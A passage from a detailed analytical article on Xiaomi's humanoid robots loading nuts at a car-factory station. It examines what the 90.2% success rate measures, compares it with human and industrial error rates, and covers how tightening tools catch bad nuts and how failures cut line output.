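Workers also use the remaining time for other jobs. Somebody who loads nuts for 19 seconds might then refill the feeder, wipe metal chips off the fixture or check the casting for cracks. In line balancing, engineers combine such small tasks until each person's total is reasonably close to the takt time. The speed of a single movement therefore affects costs even where it doesn't affect the number of cars. If a robot needs the whole slot for the nuts, somebody else has to do the other tasks, and the plant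 may save no labor.

Spare time also gives a plant room to speed up. If Xiaomi wanted 60 cars an hour from this line, every slot would shrink to 60 seconds. The one worker in the example, who might do the job in 19 seconds, would have 41 seconds left instead of 57. A robot that needed 70 seconds would have to become faster, or Xiaomi would have to build a second nut-loading station and alternate panels between the two. With two robots at each station, the job would then take four humanoids.

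## What does the 90.2% success rate measure?

The 90.2% is the success rate of the two robots together. An attempt failed if either side failed, so each robot must have succeeded on its own side in at least 90.2% of attempts.

This measure suits the station because a floor panel with nuts on only one side isn't finished. It is less useful for judging how well one robot places one nut.

### From two sides to one nut

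If the robots on the two sides failed equally often and independently of each other, the chance that both succeeded in a round would be one robot's success rate squared. The square root of 0.902 is about 0.95, so each robot would have succeeded about 95% of the time. Each would have failed in about one round out of 20, and at least one of the two would have failed in about one out of ten.

But the robots may not have failed independently. They presumably ran the same AI model under the same lights, and a batch of slightly misshapen nuts could have made both fail in the same round. Other problems, such as a hand blocking one robot's camera, wouldn't have affected the other robot, because they stood on opposite sides of the line. If every failure had hit both robots at once, each would have had a success rate of 90.2%, and if failures had never coincided, the average would have been 95.1%.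 The 95% estimate is therefore close to the best case.

One robot may also have succeeded more often than the other. Success rates of 99% and 91% would give nearly the same combined rate. Xiaomi probably has separate rates, since the trial image in ChinaEVHome shows a data display for each robot, but it announced only the combined one. Separate rates would help explain the failures. A much lower rate on one side would suggest a local fault, such as a badly adjusted feeder, while similar rates on both sides would suggest that the robots still hadn't mastered the task.

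If each robot had several nuts to place, the success rate per nut would be higher still, because one bad nut would spoil the attempt. The table below assumes that the nuts fail independently and equally often.

| Nuts per side | Success rate per nut | Average failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 1 in 20 nuts |
| 4 | 98.7% | 1 in 78 nuts |
| 8 | 99.4% | 1 in 156 nuts |
| 16 | 99.7% | 1 in 311 nuts |

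So the same 90.2% could come from a robot that fumbles one nut in 20 or one in 300. Any comparison with another success rate, including the human pass rate of about 99% implied by TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026), has to use the same unit.

### About 143 attempts

Xiaomi did not publish the number of attempts, but three hours at one attempt every 76 seconds gives an estimate of 142. At a failure rate of 9.8%, about 14 of those would have failed.

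The decimal place gives a little more evidence about the number of attempts. No whole number of successes out of 142 gives 90.2%, because 128 gives 90.1% and 129 gives 90.8%. The only total between 134 and 152 that can give 90.2% is 143, with 129 successes, and 143 rounds take three hours and one minute. This fits well but isn't proof, since the line may have run more slowly. At 90 seconds per round, for example, the robots could have made 122 attempts in about three hours, and 110 successes would also give 90.2%.

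With a sample this small, luck noticeably affects the result. Two robots that together fail one attempt in ten over the long run would average about 14 failures per 143 attempts, but they might fail 10 times in one run and 18 in the next without getting any better or worse. Either run alone would give a slightly wrong idea of their ability.

With 129 successes in 143 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 84% to 94%. Long-run success rates in this range are reasonably consistent with the trial, so the robots might fail as often as one attempt in six or as rarely as one in 17. The trial was too short to justify the decimal in "90.2%". If Xiaomi repeated it many times and calculated a 95% interval from each run, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

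Even so, the sample is large enough to rule out a true success rate of 99%. At that rate, the pair of robots would average one or two failures in 143 attempts, and 14 would be practically impossible. Their true rate in March could still have been closer to 85% or to 94%.

The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. In a factory it often does, for instance when a fixture slips out of position and several rounds fail before anyone corrects it. If the failures had always come in pairs, the interval would widen to roughly 81% to 95%. A longer trial would narrow the interval, but halving its width would take about four times as many attempts, or some 12 hours of work.

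### What Xiaomi left out

The confidence interval reflects chance variation but not how Xiaomi chose and counted the attempts. Each of the 143 attempts accounts for 0.7 percentage points, so a few generous decisions could change the result noticeably.

Whether people helped the robots is probably the most important unknown. TechRepublic raised this question in March, as did eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* (2026). The robots failed about once every 13 minutes, and after a jam somebody or something had to free the pin. If a person did this and Xiaomi counted the round as a failure, the success rate is still correct. But if someone straightened a nut in five of the 129 successful rounds, the robots' unaided success rate was only 86.7%. According to Maxam, Xiaomi claimed that the robots corrected problems without human intervention in the eight-hour test in November.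 For March, Xiaomi Tech claims only that the robot ran autonomously.

Xiaomi also hasn't explained how it counted retries. It evidently accepted small corrections, because ChinaEVHome's examples of successful placements include nuts that needed a first or second adjustment. It is less clear how Xiaomi counted cases where a robot lifted a nut off the pin and started again, or fetched a new one. Suppose each robot had one nut to place and time for one retry, and retries worked as often as first tries. A first-try success rate of 78% would then be enough to reach 95% per side, but both robots would succeed on the first try in only 60% of rounds.

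A retry doesn't delay the line if it fits into the available time. People also jiggle a part that won't go in, and Xiaomi has since tried to teach its robots to do the same. According to 辛, by July a robot that failed to insert a part could feel the resistance, adjust its posture and keep probing. But retries matter in a comparison with first-pass yield, which excludes them.

TechRepublic also asked whether the 90% included partly completed work. The both-sides rule mostly answers this, since an attempt with only one side done counted as a failure. If the sides failed independently, nearly all the failed attempts had one side done, and the robots completed about 95% of the sides. Lu's looser phrase, "90% of the work", would then understate how much they completed.

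The rule doesn't specify who or what checked that a nut was correctly in place. The tightening tool would be a fairly strict check if it could detect a badly seated nut, and a person inspecting every panel would also be reliable. If Xiaomi instead relied on the robots' own sensors, some loosely fitted nuts may have been counted as successes, because combining the sensors reduced such errors but probably didn't eliminate them.

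The 90.2% may also include late placements, because Xiaomi reports the success rate and the 76-second pace as separate results. If it counted a nut that was correctly seated after 80 seconds as a success, the share of rounds that were both correct and on time would be lower than 90.2%.

Stoppages could have reduced the number of attempts in the calculation. ChinaEVHome calls the test continuous, so a long break seems unlikely, but the robots may have paused after a jam. In ten minutes of stoppages, they would miss about eight rounds. If the robots made 143 attempts and missed another eight rounds, they completed 85.4% of the panels the line could have supplied. eWEEK asked for the robots' uptime and the number of completed cycles, which would show whether this happened.

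How Xiaomi chose these three hours could matter even more. They may have been the only long run, a typical one or the best of several. If the two robots had a long-run success rate of 87%, the best of five such runs would reach about 90% on average. One more failure in the 143 attempts would also have lowered the result to 89.5%, making headlines about a 90% success rate harder to justify. That is weak evidence of selection, because an unselected run could also land just above 90%, but a list of all the runs would remove the doubt. The length of the test may just reflect battery life, since the robots in the November test needed charging after about three hours.

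Conditions in the plant can change over days and weeks in ways that a three-hour trial won't show. eWEEK mentions differences between parts, changes in lighting, clutter and wear. The robots may have worked with nuts from a single delivery under steady light. A different batch, changing light or a worn fingertip could lower the success rate even with the same software. The confidence interval doesn't account for this because it assumes that future attempts will resemble those in the trial.

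Nobody outside Xiaomi appears to have checked the count. eWEEK, responding to Lei Jun's post, complained about the lack of independent validation, detailed performance figures and a breakdown of failures. It didn't mention the 90.2%, so Xiaomi's technical post answers part of the complaint, but the breakdown and independent validation were still missing. In July, Humanoid Guide noted that Xiaomi hadn't given the robots' uptime or level of autonomy either.

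Most of these omissions could make the robots look better than they were, but some could make them look worse. If the feeder failed to supply a nut or the slide table stuck, Xiaomi may have counted the round as a failure even though the robots had worked correctly. If three of the 14 failures happened this way, excluding those rounds would raise the success rate to 92.1%.

### Why the figure is still useful

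Xiaomi published the stricter both-sides success rate, along with examples of jammed, loose and missed nuts. The rate for each side would have been more flattering, probably close to 95%, and the rate for each nut might have been higher still.

The result also fell far short of Lei's own standard of 10,000 consecutive tasks without a failure. At a 90.2% success rate, the robots had only about a 36% chance of completing ten in a row.

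A success rate with a stated duration is far more informative than an edited demonstration. A video of five perfect placements could come from a robot that fails half the time, since such a robot gets all five right in about one of every 32 sets of five. The viewer doesn't know how many attempts were cut.

Uncut footage is better evidence of reliability, but it has to be long. In July, Lei shared what 凤凰网科技 describes as an unedited video of a robot sorting console covers, and 辛 gives its length as 15 minutes. That is enough time for about 12 rounds at the nut-loading station. Robots with a success rate of only 80% would complete all 12 about 7% of the time, so even a perfect video of that length would leave a lot of uncertainty. The eight-hour test in November was much longer, but Maxam notes that Xiaomi gave no exact success rate for it, so the three hours in March are more useful for judging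 reliability.

Humanoid Guide called the March run "an early but concrete data point", which seems fair. The 90.2% success rate is good evidence that the robots could do the job most of the time but still failed far too often to do it alone.

Xiaomi may have published a modest number because a low starting point makes later progress look more impressive, and the company did report 98% four months later. But that motive would have given it little reason to exaggerate the March result.

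## How reliable are human workers and ordinary line stations?

Workers at the nut-loading station succeed about 99% of the time, judging by the only comparison Xiaomi has published. According to 辛, the company reported in July 2026 that its robots' pass rate had reached 98%, one percentage point below the rate for manual work there. The robots' 9.8% failure rate in March was therefore about ten times the human rate.

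The "ten times" figure is rough because Xiaomi probably rounded the gap to a whole percentage point. People might fail in 0.5% to 1.5% of rounds, in which case the March robots failed between 6.5 and 20 times as often. The 99% may also cover only one side of the station, while the robots' figure covers both. Manual work would then come out right on both sides about 98% of the time, and the robots would have failed only five times as often.

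Xiaomi is the source of all the reports of the human rate. Humanoid Guide took it from TechNode, which took it from the Chinese news site Jiemian, and Christa's *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* also attributes it to the company. The Chinese term, 合格率, means the share of work that passes inspection, though TechNode's translation, "qualification rate", sounds as if it refers to the workers' training.

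Xiaomi used a different term for the robots, 成功率 (success rate). This may be habit, or the company may have counted two different things. A worker who jams a nut, frees it and seats it properly still produces a panel that passes inspection. If Xiaomi counted the same sequence as a failed attempt for a robot, the comparison is unfair to the robots.

Xiaomi hasn't published how many workers or rounds it observed either. A 1% failure rate is hard to measure in a short test. In 143 rounds, about the length of the March trial, workers who succeed 99% of the time would have nearly a one-in-four chance of making no mistakes. A month of ordinary production, with about 20,000 panels and 200 failures, would give a reliable estimate. Xiaomi presumably has such records, but it may have used a much smaller sample.

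### Human error on other assembly lines

Plugging in an electrical connector is much like placing one of these nuts. The worker lines up a small part that fits only one way round and pushes it fully into place. In *Statistical Modeling of Defect Propensity in Manual Assembly*, Krugh, Antani and colleagues (2016) used six months of production data to study nine such connectors at a car plant in South Carolina. They chose connectors with high, medium and low defect rates. Antani worked for BMW.

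They measured defects per million opportunities, where an opportunity is one chance for a defect, here presumably one connector on one car. Their charts end at 1,200 per million, so even the worst of the nine seems to have failed less than once in 800 cars. Xiaomi's human failure rate of 1% is 10,000 per million, at least eight times as high.

Xiaomi's workers may be no clumsier than those in South Carolina. If each floor panel takes eight nuts, for example, a 99% success rate per panel means about 1,250 failures per million nuts, roughly the same rate as for the worst connector. The plants may also have counted failures at different stages. A defect database includes only faults that somebody found and recorded, so it omits anything the worker fixed immediately.

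Almgren and Schaurig (2012) studied a much larger set of errors in their master's thesis, *The influence of production ergonomics on product quality*. They traced 4,682 errors, logged over 37 weeks at Volvo Trucks in Gothenburg, to 39 manual tasks. The line built about 50 trucks a day. If it ran five days a week and workers did every task on every truck, they performed the tasks about 361,000 times on about 9,250 trucks. The average error rate would be about 1.3% per task, close to Xiaomi's 1%.

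But the Volvo tasks took 11 minutes on average and often involved many parts. Volvo logged one error for every 14 hours of work. At Xiaomi, a worker who needs 19 seconds to place one nut on each side and fails once in 100 rounds would make an error every 32 minutes of handwork. Placing nuts is unlikely to be over 20 times as error-prone as assembling trucks, so Xiaomi's figure probably includes slips that would never have reached Volvo's log, or the station needs many more nuts.

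The two shortest Volvo tasks, each a little over a minute long, had about one logged error in 310 trucks and one in 1,300. At the other extreme, a group of five tasks averaged an error rate of more than 4% per task.

| Work | Errors per million | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's robots in March, per panel | 98,000 | 10 |
| Volvo truck tasks, average (Almgren and Schaurig) | 13,000 | 77 |
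| Manual work at Xiaomi's station | 10,000 | 100 |
| Volvo tasks with good working posture | 3,600 | 270 |
| Volvo tasks, wrongly placed parts only | 1,500 | 660 |
| Connectors in South Carolina (Krugh and colleagues) | under 1,200 | over 800 |

The Volvo rates in the table were estimated from the number of trucks and are probably too low. Workers noted errors on a card that travelled with the truck, and inspectors later typed them into a database, but some errors got lost at each step. Almgren and Schaurig also left out any error that they couldn't trace to a task with reasonable certainty.

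Two thirds of the errors logged on the Volvo line were missed steps, and about half of those were untied cables. People forget steps, especially in long tasks. The March robots repeated one short job, so they had few steps to miss, and the typical failures Xiaomi described were all failures to fit the nut properly. The fairest comparison is therefore with the wrongly placed parts on the Volvo line, which made up only about 12% of its errors.

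Human error rates also depend heavily on the job. Volvo's ergonomist had classed 25 of the 39 tasks as likely to cause strain injuries and the other 14 as safe. The 25 risky tasks produced 2.65 times as many errors per minute of work as the safe ones. *The impact of poor assembly ergonomics on product quality*, by Falck, Örtengren and Högberg, found a similar pattern in 55 tasks on 24,443 cars. The risk of an error was 3.0 times as high under heavy physical load as under light load, and 3.7 times as high under medium load. *Proaktiv monteringsergonomisk och geometrisk kvalitetssäkring för hållbar produktion* (Silow, Rosenqvist and Falck, 2016) reports that a later Swedish project found six to eight times as many errors under poor conditions.

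A nut weighs little, so physical load should be low at Xiaomi's station unless the worker has to lean far over the fixture. The fiddly part of the job may matter more. Altinisik, Yildirim and Topcu (2022), in *Evaluation of failure risks for manual tightening operations in automotive assembly lines*, assessed 20 operations at a Turkish car plant. They ranked starting the fastener by hand and positioning the part among the more critical risks, alongside fatigue and poor training. Some of these difficulties apparently affect robots too. The study's rankings had a correlation of 83% to 86% with the plant's failure data.

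Engineers who have no error data for a job can estimate its error rate from tables. HEART, a method Jeremy Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, gives a basic error rate of 2% for a quick, well-practised routine task that requires little skill, and 0.04% for a thoroughly familiar task done by a careful expert with time to correct mistakes. Xiaomi's 1% lies between the two. The tables were not made for car plants, though *Classification and Quantification of Human Error in Manufacturing* mentions another method that uses error probabilities from German car manufacturing.

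*Failure prediction in electrical connector assembly* (2020) attributes almost 40% of defects to human error. That figure is a share of defects, not the rate at which workers get connections wrong. If a plant had ten defects in a million connections, about four of them would be human errors.

### Errors made and errors left behind

A worker who drops a nut and picks up another has made an error, but the floor panel has no defect. Psychologists call this a slip, an error in which someone knows what to do but does it wrong. Slips like this rarely appear in factory records because they leave nothing to repair.

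Most of the errors that do get recorded are corrected on the line. At Volvo, workers with the job title "andon" corrected small faults while the truck was still moving through the stations. They usually had to finish within the nine minutes allowed at each station. If they couldn't, the truck went to one of two repair areas after the line or, for difficult faults, to a separate department that could take a whole truck apart.

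The thesis gives error rates for each of these places, and the totals can be calculated from them. Of the 4,682 errors, workers corrected about 65% on the line, 23% in the repair areas and 11% in the separate department. The error rate per task fell from 1.3% to about 0.45% by the end of the line, and the rate of errors that needed the separate department was about 0.14%. Almgren and Schaurig had to infer some of the locations from notes in the database, so these shares are approximate.

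Correcting a fault on the line took about four minutes on average, compared with about two hours in the separate department, where workers often had to remove other parts to reach it. Silow and colleagues report that repairs cost up to 10 times as much when a fault is found later in the factory, and another 12 times as much once the car is on the market. Falck, Örtengren and Rosenqvist (2014), in *Assembly failures and action cost in relation to complexity level*, analysed 47,000 cars and found that correcting errors cost 22.4 times as much for complex tasks as for simple ones.

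The effect of a 99% pass rate on the rest of Xiaomi's plant therefore depends on which errors the rate includes. If it includes every slip, and workers catch nine out of ten, only one panel in 1,000 moves on with a badly placed nut. If it includes only the errors workers leave on the fixture, the figure is one in 100, or about ten panels on a day with 1,000 cars. That would be acceptable only if the tightening tool or an inspector caught nearly all of them.

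The March robots could make small adjustments while placing a nut, so the 9.8% that failed were presumably mostly cases where adjustment didn't work or the robot didn't detect a problem. If so, these failures resemble the errors that people leave uncorrected, and the gap between robots and people is wider than the difference between the two published rates.

### What car makers expect of automated stations

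An automated station has to meet several requirements at once. The exact values differ from station to station, and car makers mostly keep them in their contracts with equipment suppliers, so the targets in this table are rules of thumb.

| Measure | What it counts | Common target | Xiaomi's robots in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Share of planned time in which the station can work | 95% to 99% | Not published |
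| First-pass yield | Share of units correct without retry or repair | Above 99% | 90.2% at most |
| Mean time between failures | Average working time from one failure to the next | Hours or days for a whole station | About 13 minutes, if every failed round counts |
| Defects per million | Faulty units or operations in a million | Tens to hundreds | 98,000 per panel |

None of these measures can replace another. Suppose one station runs without a break but spoils a tenth of its panels, while another makes perfect panels but stands still for a tenth of the day. Both deliver the same number of good panels, but the first has 100% availability and a 90% yield, while the second has 90% availability and a 100% yield. Both are a problem for the production schedule, but the first also sends faulty panels to other stations unless something stops them.

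A station's availability is its mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. A station that runs for 49 hours between failures and then needs one hour of repair has an availability of 98%. If every failure of the March robots had stopped the station, someone would have had to clear each one in 16 seconds to reach 98%.

The mean time between failures depends on what counts as a failure. Makers of industrial robot arms often advertise tens of thousands of hours, but they count only breakdowns of the arm itself, such as a worn gearbox. An arm could drop a part every ten minutes without affecting that figure. Lei Jun wrote in March that the mean time between failures was improving, but he didn't define a failure, at least in Zhang and Xing's translation.

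Later that month, Xiaomi said its robot hand had passed a test of 150,000 gripping cycles, according to GMT8 Press' *Lei Jun reveals new progress of Xiaomi's robot team* (2026). At 1,000 cars a day, that would be about five months of work with one nut per round, or less than six weeks with four. The test shows how long the hand lasts, but a hand that passes could still miss the pin in one round out of ten.

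Car makers usually measure the quality of parts they buy from suppliers in defects per million. For properties that vary on a scale, such as the diameter of a hole, they also use capability indices, which compare the spread of a process with the permitted tolerance. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors agreed on common rules for these indices in the 1990s. An index above 1.67 is generally acceptable for a new process, and one below 1.33 is not. For a well-centred process that follows a bell curve, 1.33 corresponds to about 60 defects per million, and 1.67 to less than one. The indices don't apply directly to a nut, which is either seated or not, but they roughly indicate the defect rates the industry considers normal.

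Plants often combine several of these measures into overall equipment effectiveness, which multiplies availability, speed relative to plan and the share of good units. Seiichi Nakajima, who popularised it in the 1980s, considered about 85% a very good result. His targets were availability above 90%, speed above 95% and good units above 99%. If the March robots had never stopped or run late, they would have scored 90.2% overall, above Nakajima's standard, even though their share of good units was below his 99% target. That shortfall matters more than lost time because a plant can make up lost minutes with overtime but has to find and repair every bad panel.

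### Why 99% is low on a long line

A 99% success rate would be poor for a typical station because each car passes through many stations. If ten stations each get 99% of their cars right, and their errors are independent, 90.4% of cars leave the tenth without a fault. A single station with a 90.2% success rate would produce about as many faulty cars as those ten combined.

The following table shows the share of faultless cars after longer series of stations, if nobody repairs anything along the way.

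| Number of stations | 99% each | 99.9% each | 99.99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 74.1% | 97.0% |

For 90% of cars to pass through 300 stations without a fault, each station could make only about 350 errors per million cars, or one in roughly 2,850. At 1,000 cars a day, that is about one error every three days at each station.

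On a line of 100 stations that each succeed 99.9% of the time, about 9.5% of cars would have at least one fault. If one of those stations had the success rate of Xiaomi's March robots instead, that share would nearly double, to about 18%.

Real lines include inspection and repair, so they can tolerate more errors than the table implies. Volvo aimed to send no more than 30% of its trucks to the separate repair department. If the 40 stations that Almgren and Schaurig studied all had the same fault rate, each would have to complete about 99.1% of trucks without a fault that sends them there.

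This looks similar to Xiaomi's human rate, but the Volvo stations had far more to do. Each had one to six workers and about nine minutes per truck, and together the stations put about 40 hours of work into each truck. The target allows only one serious fault in about 110 hours of work, including faults caused by bad materials and late deliveries as well as human error. A station that only places a few nuts should do much better than 99%.

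### Lei Jun's 10,000 successes

Lei's own standard, which Ma translates as "10,000 consecutive successes", was stricter still.

A station has an even chance of completing 10,000 rounds without a failure only if it fails no more than about 7 times in 100,000. People with a 99% success rate would average 100 failures in 10,000 rounds. They would have an even chance of completing just the first 69 rounds without a failure, which take less than an hour and a half at the line's fastest pace. The March robots would average 980 failures in 10,000 rounds.

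A machine could plausibly meet this standard, however. Seven in 100,000 is 70 per million, about the defect rate of a process with a capability index of 1.33, which many suppliers have to beat. At 76 seconds per round, 10,000 rounds take about 211 hours, and a good automated station might well run that long without a fault.

To show with 95% confidence that they meet the standard of no more than 7 failures in 100,000 rounds, the robots would need about 43,000 rounds in a row without a failure, or six weeks of production at 1,000 cars a day. After 10,000 rounds without a failure, the 95% confidence interval would still include failure rates of up to 30 in 100,000, about four times the standard.

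Lei may not have meant the number literally, since it mirrors the 10,000 failures he allowed the laboratory. According to GMT8 Press, Xiaomi was hoping later in March for "close to a 100% success rate" at its workstations, a much looser goal.

He could also have meant the panels that leave the station after any corrections, in which case people may already meet the standard. Suppose workers misplace a nut in 1% of rounds but notice 95% of these errors themselves, and the tightening tool detects 90% of the rest. Only 5 panels in 100,000 would then go on with a bad nut, far fewer than with either check alone.

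Robots could benefit from the same kind of checks, but the checks would have to be much more reliable because the robots fail 9.8% of the time. To get down to 7 bad panels in 100,000, the station could miss only one in 1,400 robot failures, compared with about one in 140 human failures.

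## What would the failed 9.8% do to a working line?

At the line's fastest pace, robots that fail in 9.8% of rounds would leave a nut missing or badly placed about every 13 minutes. If each failure stopped a line without buffers for one minute, the plant would build about 7% fewer cars. The loss would nearly disappear if the robots corrected most failures themselves, but it would exceed a quarter of output if each failure took five minutes to clear.

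The table below compares the March rate with the 98% that TechNode reported in July and with 99%, roughly the rate for manual work. It assumes one round every 76 seconds for all three, although Xiaomi gave no cycle time with the July figure.

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Failures per 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 13 minutes | 37 | 98 |
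| 98% | 1 hour 3 minutes | 8 | 20 |
| 99% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 4 | 10 |

Failures would come at irregular intervals. Even if every round were independent, the March robots would fail twice in a row three or four times per shift, and only about one hour in 130 would pass without a failure. At a 98% success rate, more than a third of hours would have no failures, so people near the station could get on with other work.

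After a failure, the robot may correct the nut in time, a person may reseat it, the station may stop, or the panel may move on with the fault.

### When the robot tries again

If one retry worked as often as the first attempt, 9.8% of the failed rounds would fail again, or about 1% of all rounds. The success rate would rise from 90.2% to 99.0%, about the same as for people. It would rise to 99.5% if the two sides failed independently and only the failed side had to repeat its work.

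This is probably too hopeful, because whatever caused the first failure may still be there. A nut with a damaged spline won't fit the second time either, and a jammed nut has to be pulled off the pin, against the magnet, before another can go on. If retries worked only half the time, the success rate would be 95.1%. Four out of five retries would have to work to reach 98%. The 90.2% may also include some retries already, in which case adding more would help less.

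The robot also has to detect that it has failed. If it missed one failure in five, and retries succeeded as often as first attempts, the success rate would be 97.3%.

Retries also take time. If a robot normally needs 50 seconds per round and a retry adds 35, the round lasts 85 seconds, 9 more than the 76 available. On a line without buffers, a 9-second delay in one round out of ten would reduce output by only about 1%, so even a late retry is much better than a one-minute stop. A robot that normally needs all 76 seconds would lose the full 35 seconds each time, reducing output by about 4%.

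### When a person has to help

A worker standing next to the pin could probably free a jammed nut and seat it by hand in about ten seconds. If the robot failed early in the round, the line might lose no time. But a worker who stood there all day could load the nuts, and the plant wouldn't need the robots.

More realistically, one attendant would look after several stations and come when one signals a fault. The station would wait while the attendant walks over, brings the robots to a safe stop, frees the pin, seats a nut, steps back and restarts the station. Sixty seconds is fairly quick for all of that.

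The station may also stop without anyone touching the nut, for example when a sensor detects an empty pin and the control system keeps the slide table from moving. This affects the production schedule in the same way as waiting for the attendant, since the effect depends on how long the station is stopped.

### How the tightening tool catches a bad nut

If neither the robot nor a sensor detects the failure, the slide table carries the badly placed nut to the tightening tool. This is a good place to catch the failure because the tool turns every nut anyway.

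A modern tightening tool measures torque (how hard it turns the fastener) and angle (how far it turns it). Atlas Copco, which sells such tools, says in *How to minimize reworking by monitoring torque and angle* that the two measurements together reveal faults that torque alone would miss, including missing parts and crossed threads. Threads are crossed when the fastener has gone in crooked and its ridges don't follow the right grooves.

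According to Fastener World, high torque after too small an angle suggests dirty or crossed threads. If the tool has to turn much further than usual to reach the right torque, something is interfering with the joint, such as a burr or a part that gives way. For the failures at Xiaomi's station, this suggests roughly the following.

| Nut on the pin | What the tool would probably measure |
|---|---|
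| Correctly seated | Torque and angle both within their limits |
| Missing | Hardly any torque, however far the tool turns |
| Jammed or crooked | High torque too early |
| Slightly loose | An unusual angle, or nothing unusual |

Missing nuts should therefore almost never get through. A slightly loose nut is harder to catch. The tool may pull it straight as it starts to turn, which fixes the fault, or it may drive the nut in at a small angle that looks normal.

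A plant has to decide how unusual a measurement must be before the tool rejects the nut. Ingersoll Rand's *First of all...What is a torque control with angle monitoring tightening strategy?* recommends tightening a series of fasteners without angle limits, then setting the limits three standard deviations above and below the average. If the angles of good nuts follow a bell curve, about one good nut in 370 will fall outside these limits. With one nut on each side and 1,000 cars a day, the tool would raise about five false alarms a day. That is few compared with the March robots' 98 real failures, but for robots with a 99% success rate, which would fail ten times a day, it would increase the number of alarms by half. Wider limits would avoid most false alarms but let more crooked nuts through.

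Self-tapping nuts complicate the check further. Cutting a thread takes a lot of torque, so high torque early on doesn't necessarily mean a fault. Atlas Copco's *Step Monitors*, a manual for tightening controllers, describes a setting that makes the controller ignore all torque values until the tool has turned through a set "thread cut" angle. A crooked nut does much of its damage during that part of the turn. An engineer could add a second check for it, but would have to find limits that separate a crooked cut from a normal one. Xiaomi hasn't described how its tool checks the nuts.

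Catching the fault early also protects the casting. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2019), a tool that monitors angle can stop as soon as the torque rises unusually fast, before it forces the threads. The same article warns that if a hole is too shallow, the fastener hits the bottom and the torque shoots up, so a tool that measures only torque switches off as if the joint were tight, although nothing is holding the parts together.

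Torque is a poor measure of how firmly a joint holds. According to VDA's *Inspection Process Management for Static Torques on Bolted Joints* (2024), a guideline from the German car industry's association, only 8% to 16% of the torque presses the parts together. Friction absorbs the rest. With tools that stop at a set torque, the tightest joint usually has about twice the clamping force of the loosest. At Xiaomi's station, this applies mainly to the bolt that somebody later screws into the nut. If the nut sits crooked, the bolt will meet more friction and may reach its set torque without much clamping force.

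How much checking a joint needs depends on what happens if it fails. VDI/VDE's *Minimum restrictions for application of fastening systems and tools* (2012), a guideline from two German engineering associations, puts a car joint in category A if its failure endangers life, B if it leaves the car stranded, and C otherwise. The guideline sets minimum requirements for detecting errors in each category, with separate rules for automatic stations. For category A joints, the plant has to document both the torque that controls the tool and a second variable, such as the angle, according to Desoutter, another toolmaker.

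These German rules don't bind Xiaomi, but it faces the same problem. The category of its floor nuts depends on which parts they hold, and Xiaomi hasn't said which those are. A nut for a seat or a seat belt would presumably be in category A, and one for a carpet clip in category C.

### When the fault leaves the station

If a badly seated nut gets past the tool, the next chance to find it is probably when someone screws a bolt into it. The bolt may not start, or the nut may turn with it.

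The plant can also check finished joints with a wrench. VDA's preferred method turns the fastener slightly further and records the torque this takes. Another method applies a set torque and accepts the joint if the fastener doesn't move, which shows that somebody tightened it but can't reveal excessive torque. Turning a fastener permanently changes the joint, so an inspector can't repeat the measurement on it. These checks take time, so plants usually test only a sample of joints. Sampling would quickly reveal a station that spoils one panel in ten but would easily miss one bad nut in 10,000.

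Repair is simple while the nut is still on the pin. Once the tool has driven it into the casting at an angle, somebody has to back it out, and the hole may have lost some metal. A common remedy for a damaged thread is to drill the hole out and fit a larger insert. If the design doesn't allow that, the plant may have to scrap the whole floor casting, which means it can remelt the metal but loses the work already put into the part.

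Repairing a nut later in production also requires removing whatever covers it. On the Volvo truck line, late repairs took about two hours each. At that rate, one missed nut would take as much labor as 120 one-minute corrections at the nut-loading station. If the tool caught 99% of the March robots' failures, about one bad panel a day would still get through, and repairing it would take longer than correcting all the day's other failures.

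The worst case is a nut that a bolt still threads into, that passes every check and then works loose on the road. I can't estimate this risk without knowing the joint and the checks, but it's the reason to prefer a station that stops too often over one that lets doubtful nuts through.

### How many cars would one-minute stops cost?

Suppose the line has no buffers, every other station works perfectly, and each failure stops production for 60 seconds. The average cycle is then the normal 76 seconds plus 9.8% of 60 seconds:

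76 + 0.098 × 60 = 81.9 seconds

Output would fall from about 47 cars an hour to 44, a loss of 7.2%. Over an eight-hour shift, the plant would build about 352 cars instead of 379.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other success rates and for stops of five minutes.

| Success rate | Cars per hour, 60-second stops | Loss | Cars per hour, five-minute stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
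| 90.2% | 44.0 | 7.2% | 34.2 | 27.9% |
| 98% | 46.6 | 1.6% | 43.9 | 7.3% |
| 99% | 47.0 | 0.8% | 45.6 | 3.8% |

Robots with a 98% success rate and five-minute stops would lose about as much output as the March robots would with one-minute stops. Cutting recovery time by four fifths would therefore raise output about as much as eliminating four fifths of the failures. Robotics and Automation News reported that Xiaomi considered cycle time and yield the main obstacles to wider use. The two are linked because every failure that stops the station also lengthens its average cycle.

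The assumption that every other station works perfectly is unrealistic. *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems* (Gershwin, 2016), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives a standard formula for the speed of a line without buffers, named after John Buzacott. The formula multiplies each station's chance of failure per round by its average stop length in rounds. It then adds up the results, adds 1, and divides the line's full speed by the total.

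For the March robots with 60-second stops, the station's share is 0.098 × 60/76, or about 0.077. The rest can be estimated from Lei Jun's figure of 40 cars an hour. If 40 is the average output of a line that could make 47.4 without stops, the existing stops add up to about 0.184. With the robots, the total would be 1 + 0.184 + 0.077 = 1.261, and output would fall to about 37.5 cars an hour, 2.5 fewer than now. That loss is slightly smaller than on a perfect line, because the robots can't fail while the line is already stopped.

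Without buffers, small losses at many stations add up quickly. *Manufacturing Systems Overview* (Gershwin, 2016) describes a Hewlett-Packard printer line with 100 steps and practically no buffers. The planners had assumed that each machine would be about 99% efficient and take a constant nine seconds. When the first two machines arrived, they were less efficient and often slower. Even if all 100 machines were 99% efficient, the line would run at only about half its full speed, according to Buzacott's formula.

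### What a buffer can and can't do

Xiaomi's plant probably has some protection against such stops, because the nut-loading station comes well before final assembly. If a few finished floor panels are waiting after the station, the rest of the line can use them while an attendant frees a nut. A 60-second stop would use up less than one panel.

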